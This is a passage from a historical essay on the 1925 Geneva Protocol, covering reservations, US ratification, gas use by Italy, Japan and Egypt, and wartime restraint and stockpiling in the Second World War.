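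Britain moved closer to the American position in February 1970. The foreign secretary told Parliament that the Protocol still covered other tear gases but not CS, because CS was less toxic than the smoke screens Britain had always considered lawful. Baxter and Buergenthal call this view untenable, since neither the Protocol nor Britain's earlier statements distinguish between more and less toxic tear gases. Japan accepted the American reading when it ratified the Protocol in May 1970.

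### How the United States joined in 1975

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that he would send the Protocol back to the Senate. He also renounced biological weapons altogether and the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals. Nixon submitted the Protocol on 19 August 1970 with a reservation allowing retaliation with gas and a statement that the treaty did not cover tear gas or herbicides in war.

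The Foreign Relations Committee refused to accept that statement. Its chairman, William Fulbright, wrote to Nixon in April 1971 that many members would rather postpone the Protocol than ratify it with "restrictive understandings". The committee then took no action on the Protocol. It also held back the BWC, which it received in August 1972, until the dispute was resolved. The disagreement over the scope of the use ban therefore delayed American ratification of a production ban, although the BWC did not cover tear gas.

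By then the American Chemical Society had dropped its opposition to ratification. In September 1970 it replaced its 1925 resolution with one in favour. In 1973 its board, with one dissenting vote, supported ratification "without qualification", which meant rejecting the government's exception for tear gas and herbicides. The society's president, Alan Nixon (1973), reported this in a letter to Fulbright and noted that about 70 per cent of the society's members worked in industry.

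President Gerald Ford's administration found a compromise at the end of 1974. It kept the government's interpretation of the Protocol but gave up most of what that interpretation allowed. Fred Ikle, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the committee that the president would renounce the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and around American bases. He would also renounce the first use of tear gas, except in defensive operations to save lives. Ikle's examples were riots among prisoners of war, attacks in which the enemy used civilians as a screen, the rescue of downed aircrew, and the protection of convoys behind the front.

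The senators asked whether a later president could reverse the policy. Ikle admitted that there was no formal legal obstacle, but argued that a reversal would contradict the basis on which the Senate had consented and that the political consequences made it extremely unlikely. The committee attached particular importance to this answer. The Senate approved the Protocol and the BWC unanimously on 16 December 1974, and the United States deposited its ratification of the Protocol on 10 April 1975. The compromise secured the votes but did not settle the legal question about tear gas and herbicides.

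### Which reservations remain

The right to retaliate with germs made no sense for a state that had promised in the BWC never to have any. The CWC later removed the right to retaliate with gas as well. Zanders attributes the withdrawal of most reservations to this contradiction, but many governments took a long time to act on it.

Ireland withdrew its reservation in February 1972, two months before the BWC opened for signature. The U.S. Department of State's notes list no further withdrawal until Australia's in November 1986, more than eleven years after the BWC took effect. New Zealand followed in 1989. Czechoslovakia, Mongolia, Bulgaria, Romania, Chile and Spain withdrew theirs between 1990 and 1992, as the CWC negotiations were ending. France withdrew the original reservation in November 1996, and Russia withdrew the Soviet one in January 2001.

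Some states at first withdrew only part of their reservations. Canada dropped its right to retaliate with biological weapons in 1991 and its remaining reservations in 1999. Britain changed its second reservation in November 1991, but only for biological weapons, which left it with roughly the position that the Netherlands had taken in 1930. Until then, Britain had formally kept a right to use biological weapons, although the BWC, in force for more than sixteen years, barred it from possessing them.

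By September 2002, when those notes end, sixteen states had withdrawn their reservations completely and Britain had withdrawn part of its own. The notes show no withdrawal by the United States, China, India, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Libya or Nigeria, all of which had reserved a right to retaliate. If one of these states belongs to both the BWC and the CWC, its reservation has little practical value, because the later treaties forbid the retaliation it would allow. The reservation can still matter for a state that has not joined both.

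The UN General Assembly's *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2024) asks the states that still have reservations to withdraw them. It also asks the Secretary-General to report to the Assembly's 81st session, which opened in September 2026. The Assembly adopted the measure as resolution 79/48 on 2 December 2024, by 181 votes to none with two abstentions. The Assembly has passed a resolution on the subject every two years in December since at least 2016, so the next is due at the end of 2026.

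### Does the ban now bind every state?

The drafters hoped that all states would accept the ban as part of international law. The ban can bind even states that haven't ratified it if it becomes customary international law, the set of rules that states follow because they believe the law requires them to. Zanders reports that most countries and legal scholars now consider the Protocol customary law.

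It is less clear when the ban became customary law. According to the older summary on NTI's website, the American government believed by 1943 that the ban on first use already had. But the Army's 1956 manual took no position on the question, and in 1960 the Defense Department opposed even a declaration against first use. If the government had believed the law already bound it, it would have had little to lose from such a declaration.

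The scope of the customary rule is also uncertain. The same summary states with confidence only that custom prohibits first use. If custom goes no further, a state outside the BWC and the CWC might still claim a right to reply in kind. The votes and abstentions of 1969 make it hard to show that the customary rule covered tear gas and herbicides at that time.

Even a customary rule that bans only first use closes the largest gap in the original contracts, because it binds and protects states that never joined the Protocol. In the 1941 example, such a rule would have made Japan's attack on British troops unlawful, as well as any earlier British gas attack on Japan. The 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court borrowed the Protocol's wording on gas to define a war crime, so individuals can now be prosecuted for an act that the Protocol forbade only to states.

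## What happened when Italy and Japan used gas?

Italy ratified the Protocol on 3 April 1928 and invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Grip and Hart (2009), in *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War*, date Ethiopia's accession to 20 September 1935, less than two weeks before the invasion, and find no sign that either country made reservations. Some lists of members give 7 October for Ethiopia. If that date is right, the Protocol did not bind the two countries to each other for the first four days of the war. The difference hardly matters, because the first reliable reports of gas use date from late December, when both countries were bound not to use it against each other.

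The Protocol was especially important here because a major older treaty did not apply. In March 1936 the American secretary of state explained in *The Secretary of State to the Minister Resident in Ethiopia (Engert)* (Hull, 1936) that Italy had never ratified the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare. Italy and Ethiopia therefore did not have to observe that convention towards each other.

### Mustard gas in Ethiopia

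Italy began using gas during an Ethiopian counter-offensive that held up its advance and temporarily cut some of its supply lines. Italian aircraft first dropped tear gas and an asphyxiating gas over the Takkaze valley. They then dropped bombs filled with mustard gas, an oily liquid that blisters the skin, eyes and lungs, and later sprayed it from tanks fitted to the aircraft.

Walter Holmes, reporting for *The Times* of London, described the effects in a letter summarised by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. One type of container was about four feet long and released some forty pounds of liquid when it hit the ground. In thick bush the liquid stayed on the leaves for two or three days and burned anyone who brushed past, including peasants going about their work. Ethiopian soldiers had no masks or protective suits, and most wore sandals or went barefoot. The Italians could therefore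 use mustard gas to protect the flanks of their supply routes and lines of attack.

The surviving figures on quantity measure different things. A 1941 US Army intelligence bulletin, cited by Grip and Hart, reported that Italy used 4,336 mustard gas bombs and 540 bombs of an arsenic-based irritant against the Ethiopians. The Ethiopian Red Cross reported that shipments of 45 tons of mustard gas, 265 tons of asphyxiating agents and 7,483 gas bombs passed through the Suez Canal in the second half of 1935.

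The number of victims is much less certain. Emperor Haile Selassie said mustard gas killed tens of thousands. A 1962 Soviet book put Ethiopian casualties in the whole war at 50,000, including 15,000 from gas. Grip and Hart doubt that anyone will ever establish accurate numbers. The emperor thought the early bombs had little effect and blamed spraying for most of the harm, but Grip and Hart report that bombs caused most of the gas casualties.

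The best evidence that Italy used gas comes from foreign doctors. John Melly, who led the British Red Cross ambulance, reported about 150 severe mustard gas burns in three days around the start of March 1936, and 200 to 300 more cases later that month. Many of the patients were women and children. Some victims were temporarily blind and could not find their way to the ambulance, so the staff opened a separate clinic about a mile away.

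Some witnesses contradicted the Ethiopian account. A Belgian lieutenant who had advised an Ethiopian army on the southern front was present at seventy or eighty bombardments and never saw a gas victim. He thought the Ethiopians had mistaken incendiary bombs for gas. The Italian Red Cross pointed out that Ethiopia had listed gas attacks on the town of Makale at a time when Italian troops held it. These objections cast doubt on parts of the Ethiopian list, but they do not explain the burns that several foreign medical teams treated. Italian forces sometimes made captured medical staff sign statements denying the accusations. In 1996, sixty years after the war, Italy officially admitted that it had used chemical weapons.

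### Italy's claim of lawful reprisal

During the war, the Italian government avoided a direct answer. In March 1936 the Committee of Thirteen, which the League Council had asked to examine the conflict, invited Italy to comment on the accusations. Italy replied on 3 April, complaining of a "tendentious version" of the facts without stating whether its forces had used gas.

By the end of April, Italy was relying on the argument that the Protocol had no clause taking away the right of reprisal. A reprisal is a normally illegal act that a state commits to make an enemy stop breaking the laws of war. Italy accused Ethiopian forces of torturing and beheading prisoners, mutilating the wounded, killing non-combatants and using expanding bullets. Grip and Hart accept that both armies committed atrocities.

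The Protocol has no clause on reprisals, which left open whether a state could use gas to punish offences unrelated to gas. A later SIPRI study of the law concludes that it could not, partly because other members had made reservations allowing retaliation for gas or germs. Those reservations would have made little sense if members had believed that any war crime released them from the ban. The Committee of Thirteen told Italy that Ethiopian atrocities could not justify gas, and the Portuguese delegate condemned its use for any reason. If Italy's view had prevailed, almost any war could have provided an excuse for gas, since each side usually accuses the other of atrocities.

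The order of events also counts against Italy. *Force versus law* (1998), a history of the Red Cross's part in the conflict, lists the reasons Mussolini gave for using gas. The table shows these reasons alongside the attacks and Italy's statements to the League.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 October 1935 | Mussolini justifies gas as a last resort "to overcome enemy resistance" |
| 16 December 1935 | He justifies it "for supreme reasons of defence" |
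| 22–23 December 1935 | Ethiopia reports the first gas attacks, in the Takkaze region |
| 28 December 1935 | He refers to the enemy's methods of war for the first time |
| 9 January 1936 | He justifies it "in case of necessity" |
| 11 April 1936 | Italy tells the League that it must punish Ethiopian atrocities |

Mussolini had thus accepted the use of gas two months before he first mentioned Ethiopian conduct as a reason.

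### What the League did

The League had already imposed sanctions on Italy in October 1935 because the invasion broke the League's founding treaty, the Covenant. It added no separate penalty for using gas.

The sanctions began with an arms embargo, which fifty member states were enforcing by mid-December. Other measures banned loans to Italy, imports of Italian goods, and exports to Italy of certain raw materials, but not oil. The arms embargo named mustard gas and other chemicals meant for war. States could still lawfully make these chemicals, so the committee that drew up the list wanted to stress that nobody should export them to Italy. The embargo did little to limit Italy's supply, because Italy made its own mustard gas and the German chemist Hugo Stoltzenberg had helped it set up production. The Suez Canal also stayed open to Italian ships.

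Ethiopia sent its first protest about gas on 30 December 1935 and repeated it through the winter and spring. In April 1936 the League Council adopted a resolution recalling that the Protocol bound both Italy and Ethiopia, but the resolution did not declare that Italy had broken it.

League experts had foreseen that the facts would be hard to establish. In 1932 and 1933 a committee of the League's Disarmament Conference recommended that qualified people already in or near the war zone investigate any reported gas attack at once. If they confirmed it, other states were to give the victim medical and technical help and consider cutting off the attacker's supplies. The Italian delegate thought the proposed penalties were too mild. Governments never adopted the scheme. On 22 January 1936, a month after the first gas attacks, the League Council postponed the conference, which never met again.

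Other outside help was limited. The Ethiopian Red Cross asked for gas masks in March 1936, but the ICRC thought it could appeal only for masks for medical staff and their patients. Its president told colleagues in July that the ICRC had kept silent because it did not know the truth. But a British note to the League in April had reported that an ICRC delegate, Marcel Junod, had seen gas used and suffered from it.

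Haile Selassie addressed the League Assembly on 30 June 1936, eight weeks after Italian troops occupied his capital, Addis Ababa. He described aircraft flying in groups of nine to eighteen and spraying a continuous fog over soldiers, villages, cattle, rivers and pastures. He warned that Europe would face the same danger if it accepted what Italy had done. In the text published by BlackPast, an online archive of Black history, he asked the delegates, "What reply shall I have to take back to my people?" A week later the League's sanctions committee proposed that members lift their sanctions against Italy on 15 July.

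The main obstacle was political. Britain and France, the League's strongest members, both saw Italy as a possible ally against Germany. The United States stayed out too, and Hull wrote that his government could hardly offer its help over a treaty it had not ratified. Because the Senate had not acted in 1926, Washington had a reason to do nothing ten years later.

### Gas and germ warfare in China

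Japan signed the Protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until May 1970. It therefore had no duty to China under the Protocol when full-scale war began in July 1937, although China had been a member since 1929.

Older law may still have bound Japan. Japan and China had both accepted the Hague Declaration of 1899, but it covered only gas spread by projectiles, and Japanese troops also released gas from canisters on the ground. The declaration stopped applying in December 1941, when the United States, which had not accepted it, entered the war. The general Hague ban on poison may also have covered gas. If the ban on gas had already become customary law, it bound Japan as well, but in the 1930s many governments and lawyers were unsure that it had.

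The Japanese army mostly used tear gas and agents that cause sneezing and vomiting. It used them heavily in the campaign for Wuhan in 1938, generally to drive Chinese soldiers from their positions before an assault. It used the blister agents mustard gas and lewisite less often. At Yichang in October 1941, a Japanese garrison under attack used both to hold the city. Chinese estimates reach about 2,000 gas attacks and tens of thousands of casualties during the war, but they are hard to check.

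Japanese officers interrogated after the war admitted using irritants. According to SIPRI, they claimed that international law did not prohibit these agents because they caused neither death nor permanent injury. The United States later defended its use of tear gas in Vietnam in much the same way. But the officers' argument conflicted with the position of their own government, which had supported the British view in 1930 that the Protocol covered tear gas, and it could not justify the use of mustard gas.

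Japan used biological weapons too. Unit 731, a secret army unit near Harbin in occupied Manchuria, killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments, by the usual estimate. It and related units dropped plague-infected fleas on Quzhou and Ningbo in 1940 and on Changde in 1941, and spread other diseases in Zhejiang province in 1942. The death toll from the resulting epidemics remains disputed. In the early 1970s SIPRI suggested only that Japan might have used biological weapons, at least experimentally. The evidence became much stronger in later decades, and in 2002 a Tokyo court found that Japan had waged biological warfare in China but rejected the victims' claims for compensation.

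The League was even slower to act for China than it had been for Ethiopia. In May 1938 China complained that Japanese forces in Shandong had used poison gas repeatedly and were preparing to use more. The Council responded that international law condemned the use of toxic gases, and the Assembly later made a similar statement about chemical and bacteriological weapons. SIPRI notes that neither body mentioned the Protocol, and takes this as a sign that the members believed in a wider ban that also bound states that had not joined it. By then Japan had left the League, and the statements carried no penalties.

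No country threatened force until after the United States had entered the war. In June 1942 President Roosevelt warned that if Japan continued to use gas against China, the United States would retaliate in kind. A year later he called such weapons "outlawed by the general opinion of civilized mankind" and promised not to use them first. Reports of Japanese gas attacks in China continued, but the United States did not carry out its threat. In 1944 Japan reportedly told the Americans that it had not used gas in the war and would not use it as long as the Allies did not.

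The Tokyo war crimes tribunal also failed to enforce the rule. Prosecutors accused Japan of using poison gas in China, basing the charge on the Hague rules and Article 171 of the Versailles treaty. The tribunal never discussed the charge or mentioned it in its judgement. Meanwhile, American investigators gave the leaders of Unit 731 immunity from prosecution in return for their research data. In 1949 a Soviet military court in Khabarovsk convicted Japanese servicemen of preparing and using biological weapons, but it relied on Soviet domestic law.

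Japanese forces left many chemical shells behind in China. The CWC requires a state to declare and destroy chemical weapons it abandoned on another state's territory after 1 January 1925. Japan and China were still recovering and destroying these shells when the last declared stockpile elsewhere was destroyed in July 2023. Their plan for the largest site, at Haerbaling in Jilin province, runs until 2027.

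### Egypt's use of gas in Yemen

Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas, and other states condemned the attacks or remained silent but did not stop them. Egypt's use of gas in Yemen, in a fairly minor war after the UN had replaced the League, makes it less convincing to blame this on the League's weakness or the approach of a world war.

In Yemen's civil war in the 1960s, Egyptian forces fought for the republicans against the royalists, who supported the deposed imam. Egypt had been a party to the Protocol since 1928, but it could argue that it had made no promise to the royalists and that the Protocol did not cover civil wars.

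The first reports of gas came in 1963. That October, a minister told the British Parliament that the UN Secretary-General had received no evidence to support them (Hansard, 1963). Diplomatic Courier's *The Tenuous Taboo* argues that the muted reaction encouraged President Gamal Abdel Nasser to try more powerful weapons. The sequence fits this argument but does not prove it, because Nasser also had military reasons to escalate.

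On 5 January 1967 an air raid on the village of Ketaf killed about 120 people, according to ICRC (1967), and survivors alleged the use of gas. A month earlier the UN General Assembly had called on all states to observe the Protocol's principles, by 91 votes to none, with four abstentions that did not include Egypt.

An ICRC medical team reached another bombed village in May. Its report, printed in full in U.S. News & World Report's *How Nasser Used Poison Gas* (1967), cites witnesses who said that 75 people died of gas shortly after a raid on 10 May. Facts on File's *Yemeni Civil War* (1967) gives an ICRC figure of 318 people killed by gas in five villages on three days that month. Estimates for the whole war vary widely, but NTI's *Egypt Chemical Overview* describes the evidence as strong that Egypt used mustard gas and phosgene, a lung-damaging gas.

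Egypt denied the accusations and said it would accept a UN investigation. The Soviet Union protected Egypt from condemnation in the Security Council (Weatherhead Center, *Forgotten Gas Attacks in Yemen Haunt Syria Crisis*). Western governments did not press the matter very hard either. In February 1967 a British minister refused to raise Egypt's attacks in the Council because British policy was one of "non-involvement" (Hansard, 1967). When a member of Parliament asked again in June, the minister replied that Britain was concentrating its efforts at the UN on the Arab-Israeli conflict.

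The ICRC acted differently in Yemen than it had in 1936. It appealed publicly to the warring parties in January 1967. In June it sent them its doctors' findings and asked them never to use methods that the Protocol prohibited. It received no reports of gas after that, though Hansard's *Yemen Poison Gas* records reports of several attacks in July. By then, Egypt was withdrawing part of its army after Israel had defeated it in June. The withdrawal probably did more to end the attacks than the appeals did.

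The victims in all three wars had no comparable weapons, and when Iraq began using gas in the 1980s, Iran was also poorly equipped to retaliate in kind. These cases show that the Protocol's main practical sanction, the victim's freedom to retaliate in kind, was useless to a victim without gas. They are too few to prove that the ability to retaliate would have protected these countries.

### Did the rule survive the violations?

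None of the three governments claimed a general right to use poison gas, and no state withdrew from the Protocol in response to these wars. Italy assured the League in April 1936 that it intended to comply.

One can still argue that the rule was worthless without enforcement. Gas helped Italy win its war in seven months, and the League lifted sanctions ten weeks after Addis Ababa fell. The Tokyo tribunal did not convict Japan's commanders for using gas, and Egypt faced no visible consequences. In April 1936 the British delegate to the League asked what any treaty would be worth to ordinary people if a country could tear up the Protocol. Grunden and Tuovinen call the Protocol at best "a qualified success" and suggest that deterrence and technical difficulties may explain much of other states' restraint.

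SIPRI's legal study takes the opposite view, that other governments' reactions to the violations confirmed the rule. Those governments either disbelieved the reports or treated the attacks as breaches of an existing rule. Italy argued for an exception for reprisals, and the Japanese officers argued that their gases were too mild to count. Both arguments implied that using lethal gas without an excuse was wrong.

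Italy and Japan both had other reasons to hide their use of gas, so their concealment is weaker evidence of the rule's influence than it first appears. Italy wanted to escape sanctions in the spring of 1936, and after June 1942 Japan had to consider Roosevelt's threat of retaliation. But these motives partly depended on the rule, since admitting to using gas would have done each government less harm if nobody had thought it was illegal. The rule therefore probably affected what governments were willing to admit, even when it did not stop their armies from using gas.

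This did little to help the victims, and in one way it may have made matters worse. A government that fears the consequences of admitting it used gas has a reason to deny the evidence and pressure witnesses, as Italy did with captured medical staff, and the Protocol provided no investigators who could contradict the denials.

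## Did the pledge prevent gas warfare in the Second World War, and what did it do to arsenals?

The victims in Ethiopia, China and Yemen could not retaliate with gas, but both sides in Europe could after 1939. Neither used it on the battlefield, apart from a few small or disputed incidents. The environmental scientist Von Hippel (2022) estimates that their combined stocks reached half a million tons by the end of the war, five times the weight that armies had used in the First World War.

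Many soldiers had expected a gas war. A British military review of July 1939 predicted that chemical troops would see more use than in the First World War. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) cites the review and compares gas with two other methods that governments had condemned between the wars: submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. When war broke out, governments recognised limits on all three. The limit on submarines soon failed, and the limit on bombing cities failed in 1940. Germany had accepted treaty rules on submarines in 1936, so a legal ban was not enough by itself. A good explanation of why the limit on gas held should also explain why the other two failed.

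During the same years, the Nazis murdered millions of Jews and other civilians with gas, mainly carbon monoxide and a cyanide pesticide called Zyklon B. According to Chambers, in *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare*, Allied leaders did not regard this as chemical warfare. The Protocol bans use "in war" and binds its members only towards each other. The victims were captives under German control, and some were German citizens. After the war, courts treated the killings as murder and crimes against humanity, which are crimes regardless of the method used.

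### Fear of retaliation

Britain and Germany assured each other at the start of the war that they would not use gas first. British planning then concentrated on how to reply if Germany did. The Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) records Winston Churchill's instruction of 28 September: "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply". The chiefs asked the Air Ministry for plans that would allow instant retaliation.

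Churchill later extended the threat to protect the Soviet Union. In a broadcast on 10 May 1942, he promised to treat an unprovoked gas attack on the Russians as an attack on Britain, and to answer it with gas against military targets across Germany. Germany replied that its industry was far better equipped for gas warfare. British military leaders disliked the promise because they could not check whether a Soviet report of a German gas attack was true.

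Rumours of German preparations continued. In an April 1943 telegram to Stalin, Churchill offered to repeat his warning (Churchill Archives Centre, 1943). President Roosevelt at first saw no use in making his own statement (Dunn, *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation*, 29 April 1943), but in June he threatened to retaliate against enemy munitions centres and seaports. This was his third such warning in twelve months, according to an American newspaper report headed *GAS*. Berlin radio denied any plan to use gas and accused the Allies of seeking an excuse to use weapons "barred by international agreements", according to the Evening Post's *German Repudiation* (1943).

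The best evidence that such threats worked comes from a meeting in May 1943, when Hitler discussed using gas against the Soviet army with his armaments minister, Albert Speer, and Otto Ambros, a chemist at the firm I. G. Farben. Germany had a secret advantage in nerve agents, chemicals that disrupt the nervous system and can kill through the skin as well as the lungs. Gerhard Schrader, another of the firm's chemists, had discovered the first one, tabun, in 1936 while looking for insecticides, and in 1938 he made sarin, which was ten times as toxic. Ambros told Hitler that the Allies knew about tabun too and could make more of it than Germany.

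He was wrong, because the Allies had no nerve agents. Von Hippel suggests that Ambros may have misread a gap in American scientific journals, which arose because censors were blocking papers on the insecticide DDT. If the story is accurate, Germany was deterred partly by a mistaken belief about Allied weapons. But the story comes partly from the Nuremberg trials, where Ambros was a defendant and had good reason to present himself as the man who restrained Hitler.

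Churchill reopened the question in July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London and the government expected rockets to follow. He asked his military chiefs to have the use of gas against Germany studied "in cold blood by sensible people". He thought moral objections absurd, because everybody had used gas in the First World War and everybody now bombed cities, which had been considered forbidden during that war. The chiefs reported on 26 July that starting chemical warfare would do more harm than good. Churchill gave way three days later, complaining that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

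The British politician Julian Lewis argues in *Churchill and Gas* (2013) that this episode proves mutual deterrence was the whole explanation. He says that the Protocol had virtually no effect, that the chiefs' report left out moral considerations entirely, and that the Nazis gassed Jews because their victims could not hit back. But the camps are poor evidence about military restraint, since the Nazis also shot enormous numbers of equally defenceless people. The chiefs' military reasons also went beyond retaliation, since Legro reports that they did not want gas to displace explosive and incendiary bombs, which they considered well tried. And Churchill had no moral doubts himself, but he still counted the parsons among his obstacles.

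Deterrence explains some of the other evidence poorly. Fear of retaliation did not stop either side from bombing cities. In 1940 Britain's gas stocks were small and Germany was winning, yet Germany did not use gas. In the spring of 1945 Germany had little left to lose but still took great care to avoid a gas war.

American restraint in the Pacific is even harder to explain. American troops faced Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels, where gas would have been very effective. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the United States held back although it faced no threat of retaliation in kind. This overstates the case a little, because Japan had gas and could have used more of it against China. But Japan could not have reached American cities with gas, and American forces were already using flamethrowers to burn Japanese soldiers out of the same caves.

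### Armies that did not want gas

Legro himself argues that gas went unused because the armed forces of both countries disliked it. Many British officers remembered how civilian chemists had interfered in the First World War and how gas had complicated the battlefield. The army looked down on technical specialists and had little money for new weapons. The Royal Air Force was more open to gas but would not give up high explosives for it. German commanders planned fast advances by tanks and motorised troops, and gas would have clogged their supply lines and slowed them.

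These attitudes affected how the two sides handled incidents. In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo used mustard gas and killed several Germans. The German command assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In the summer of 1941 German units filed five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. Their superiors conceded that the Soviets had perhaps dropped a single gas bomb, and took no action.

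Britain behaved similarly. In late 1940 its commander in the Middle East heard that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia and suggested threatening retaliation. The War Office refused, because a threat it could not carry out might encourage Germany, and forbade publicity about any Italian gas attack. In 1942 the army preferred to ignore strong evidence of Japanese gas use in China because India was vulnerable. The chiefs still refused to accept such evidence in 1944, when India was no longer in danger.

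The Washington experts had feared in 1922 that governments would use ambiguous evidence of gas use as an excuse for gas warfare. In Europe, governments that wanted to avoid a gas war did nothing when the evidence was ambiguous, and sometimes even when it was fairly clear. It may have helped that the Protocol had no investigators, since governments would have found it harder to ignore an official finding against Germany or the Soviet Union.

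Military attitudes also help to explain why the limits on submarines and bombing failed. The German navy saw attacks on trade as central to war, and British air doctrine was built around bombing the enemy's industry and morale. But it is hard to separate distaste for gas from fear. The War Office's decisions about Italy and Japan involved both, as Legro partly acknowledges. His account also does not fit easily with the size of the stocks, including the German air force's half a million gas bombs. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, states that the German army had no qualms about adding gas to its arsenal, and gives more practical reasons for not using it. Many of the newest agents were not ready for delivery when the war began, conventional attacks succeeded early on, and raw materials later ran short.

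A blunter version of the argument is that gas doesn't work well for modern armies. ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), a military history blog post, compares it to bombing from airships, which armies no longer do. This fits the German army's preference for speed, and it would explain why gas appeared mainly in wars against poorly equipped enemies. It explains less well why American forces didn't use gas against Japanese troops in caves in the Pacific. Price and Tannenwald also note that military planners had often judged gas useful, and all the major armies of the Second World War considered it significant.

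### The stigma and the pledge

Price and Tannenwald accept that deterrence and poor preparation mattered. They ask why governments dreaded retaliation with gas more than retaliation with incendiary bombs, and why armies were unprepared for gas after using so much of it by 1918. They answer that law and public disgust had set gas apart as a weapon that should not be used. They think that without this stigma, armies would probably have made gas part of their ordinary equipment, as they did with other inventions of the First World War.

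They attribute the stigma partly to luck. The delegates of 1899 accepted a ban on gas shells largely because they thought it unimportant. Later conferences could then present each new ban as a restatement of an old one. In the 1920s, American and British supporters of gas warfare exaggerated its future dangers to protect their budgets and chemical tariffs. The exaggeration frightened the public and increased demand for a ban.

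This account explains restraint in the Pacific better than deterrence does, and a survey of American soldiers offers some support. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) reports that, in a representative sample of enlisted men in Hawaii in 1944, 24 per cent favoured using gas first against Japan and 67 per cent favoured using it only in retaliation. So nine out of ten would have used gas in some circumstances, but most rejected first use, as the Protocol did, although their country had not joined it. Soldiers who had been exposed to tear gas in training were less willing to use chemical weapons.

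The argument that stigma explains the restraint is hard to test, because stigma is difficult to observe apart from that restraint. Bombing civilians was also widely condemned in 1939, and the condemnation collapsed within a year or so. Churchill compared such rules to changing fashions in skirts. If gas had been used, historians might have concluded that the stigma against it was weak.

There is some direct evidence that the pledge itself mattered. In June 1940, when a German invasion seemed close, the head of the British army, Sir John Dill, proposed using gas first against the landing troops. In a reply quoted by The Herald, the director of home defence objected that this meant "throwing away the incalculable moral advantage of keeping our pledges" and warned that German retaliation would be very serious for a crowded island. Another general wrote that using gas first would make some people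 wonder whether it mattered which side won. Churchill supported Dill, but by late September he was instructing the chiefs that Britain should never use gas first.

Lewis's claim that the Protocol had virtually no effect is therefore too strong, though one officer's memo is weak evidence for a much larger effect. The Protocol most likely helped by giving both sides a simple, shared rule that they could reaffirm in 1939 and later back with threats. "No gas" was easier to follow than a limit on bombing, which depended on what counted as a military target and how accurately crews could hit it at night. Fear of retaliation gave leaders a reason to respect the rule, and few officers pressed them to break it because the armies had little interest in gas.

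### Why a promise not to use gas first led to stockpiles

A state needed gas to use its right to retaliate in kind, and it could build up a large stock without breaking its promise. It could also describe the stock as a way to make its enemies keep their promises.

A country that wanted to be able to retaliate with gas needed a stock before it was attacked. General Hermann Ochsner, who supervised chemical weapons for the German army, argued that when both sides were equally prepared, the attacker had the advantage because he could choose the time and place. A country that waited until the first gas attack to build factories could not have retaliated for months. Because nobody inspected the enemy's factories, each government had to guess how much gas it needed, and had good reason to guess high.

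British policy followed this logic through the war. Churchill complained in 1940–41 that the stockpile was growing too slowly and wanted those responsible "beaten up". In November 1941 the government approved more capacity for mustard gas and phosgene to meet the Air Ministry's programme. Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, Churchill proposed moving some workers out of gas production. The Inter-Services Committee on Chemical Warfare advised him to wait until after the assault, and he agreed to look at the question again thirty days later.

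Figures for wartime output vary between accounts. The estimates usually quoted, in rounded tonnes of chemical agent, are these:

| Country | Approximate wartime output |
|---|---|
| United States | 135,000 |
| Soviet Union | 120,000 |
| Germany | 70,000 |
| Britain | 40,000 |
| Japan | 8,000 |

These figures add up to about 370,000 tonnes, well below von Hippel's half a million, perhaps because some totals include older stocks or other materials. He also gives a German production rate of 12,000 tons a month for all gases, including incendiaries. At that rate Germany would have made its estimated wartime output in about six months, so the figure is probably for capacity rather than actual production. Germany made roughly 12,000 tonnes of tabun in total but only small quantities of sarin.

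Of the two largest producers, the Soviet Union was a member with a right to retaliate, while the United States was not a member and needed no legal excuse for its stocks. The right to retaliate therefore cannot have been the main cause of the American build-up, but it did make stockpiling compatible with membership. A member government could condemn gas in public and order more of it without contradicting itself.

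*The legacy of chemical weapons, a century on from the ban* (Maskell, 2026) criticises the Protocol for leaving states free to develop nerve agents. But a production ban without inspectors or enforcement did not prevent them either. The Versailles treaty had banned Germany from producing chemical weapons, but Hitler rejected the treaty's military clauses in 1935, and Schrader discovered the nerve agent tabun the following year.

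### The disaster at Bari

Weapons held for retaliation could kill people even if nobody used them. By late 1943 the Allies were shipping mustard gas to Italy in case Germany started a gas war there. The American ship *John Harvey* was in Bari harbour with 2,000 mustard gas bombs of 100 pounds each when German aircraft raided the port on 2 December. The ship caught fire and exploded. Mustard gas mixed with the oil on the water, where many sailors were swimming, and a toxic cloud drifted over the town.

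Because the cargo was secret, medical staff did not know what they were treating. They wrapped survivors in blankets without first washing the oil and mustard gas off their skin, which prolonged the exposure. At least 617 servicemen and merchant seamen suffered mustard gas injuries, and 83 of them died. This was about one in seven, compared with one in thirty among British gas casualties in the First World War. Nobody counted the civilian victims reliably. Legro puts civilian deaths at around 1,000, while von Hippel says the number is unknown.

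Allied commanders imposed censorship, and medical reports described the injuries only in general terms. When the news leaked, the Combined Chiefs of Staff announced that the Allies would not use gas unless the enemy used it first, and called the accident a "calculated risk". They had reason to worry about how it looked, because a ship full of mustard gas near the front could have been either a reserve for retaliation or preparation for a first strike. The Protocol gave the Germans no way to tell which.

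A similar accident reportedly happened after the landing at Anzio in January 1944, when a German shell hit an Allied depot and released gas towards the German lines. A former British propaganda official later said that the Allied commander quickly told his German counterpart it was an accident, and that the German believed him. In April 1945 an accident at a depot in central Germany contaminated the countryside for twenty kilometres around it. The German high command suggested telling the Allies where its gas stores were so that they would not mistake such an accident for an attack, but Hitler refused.

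### Spending before the war and stocks after it

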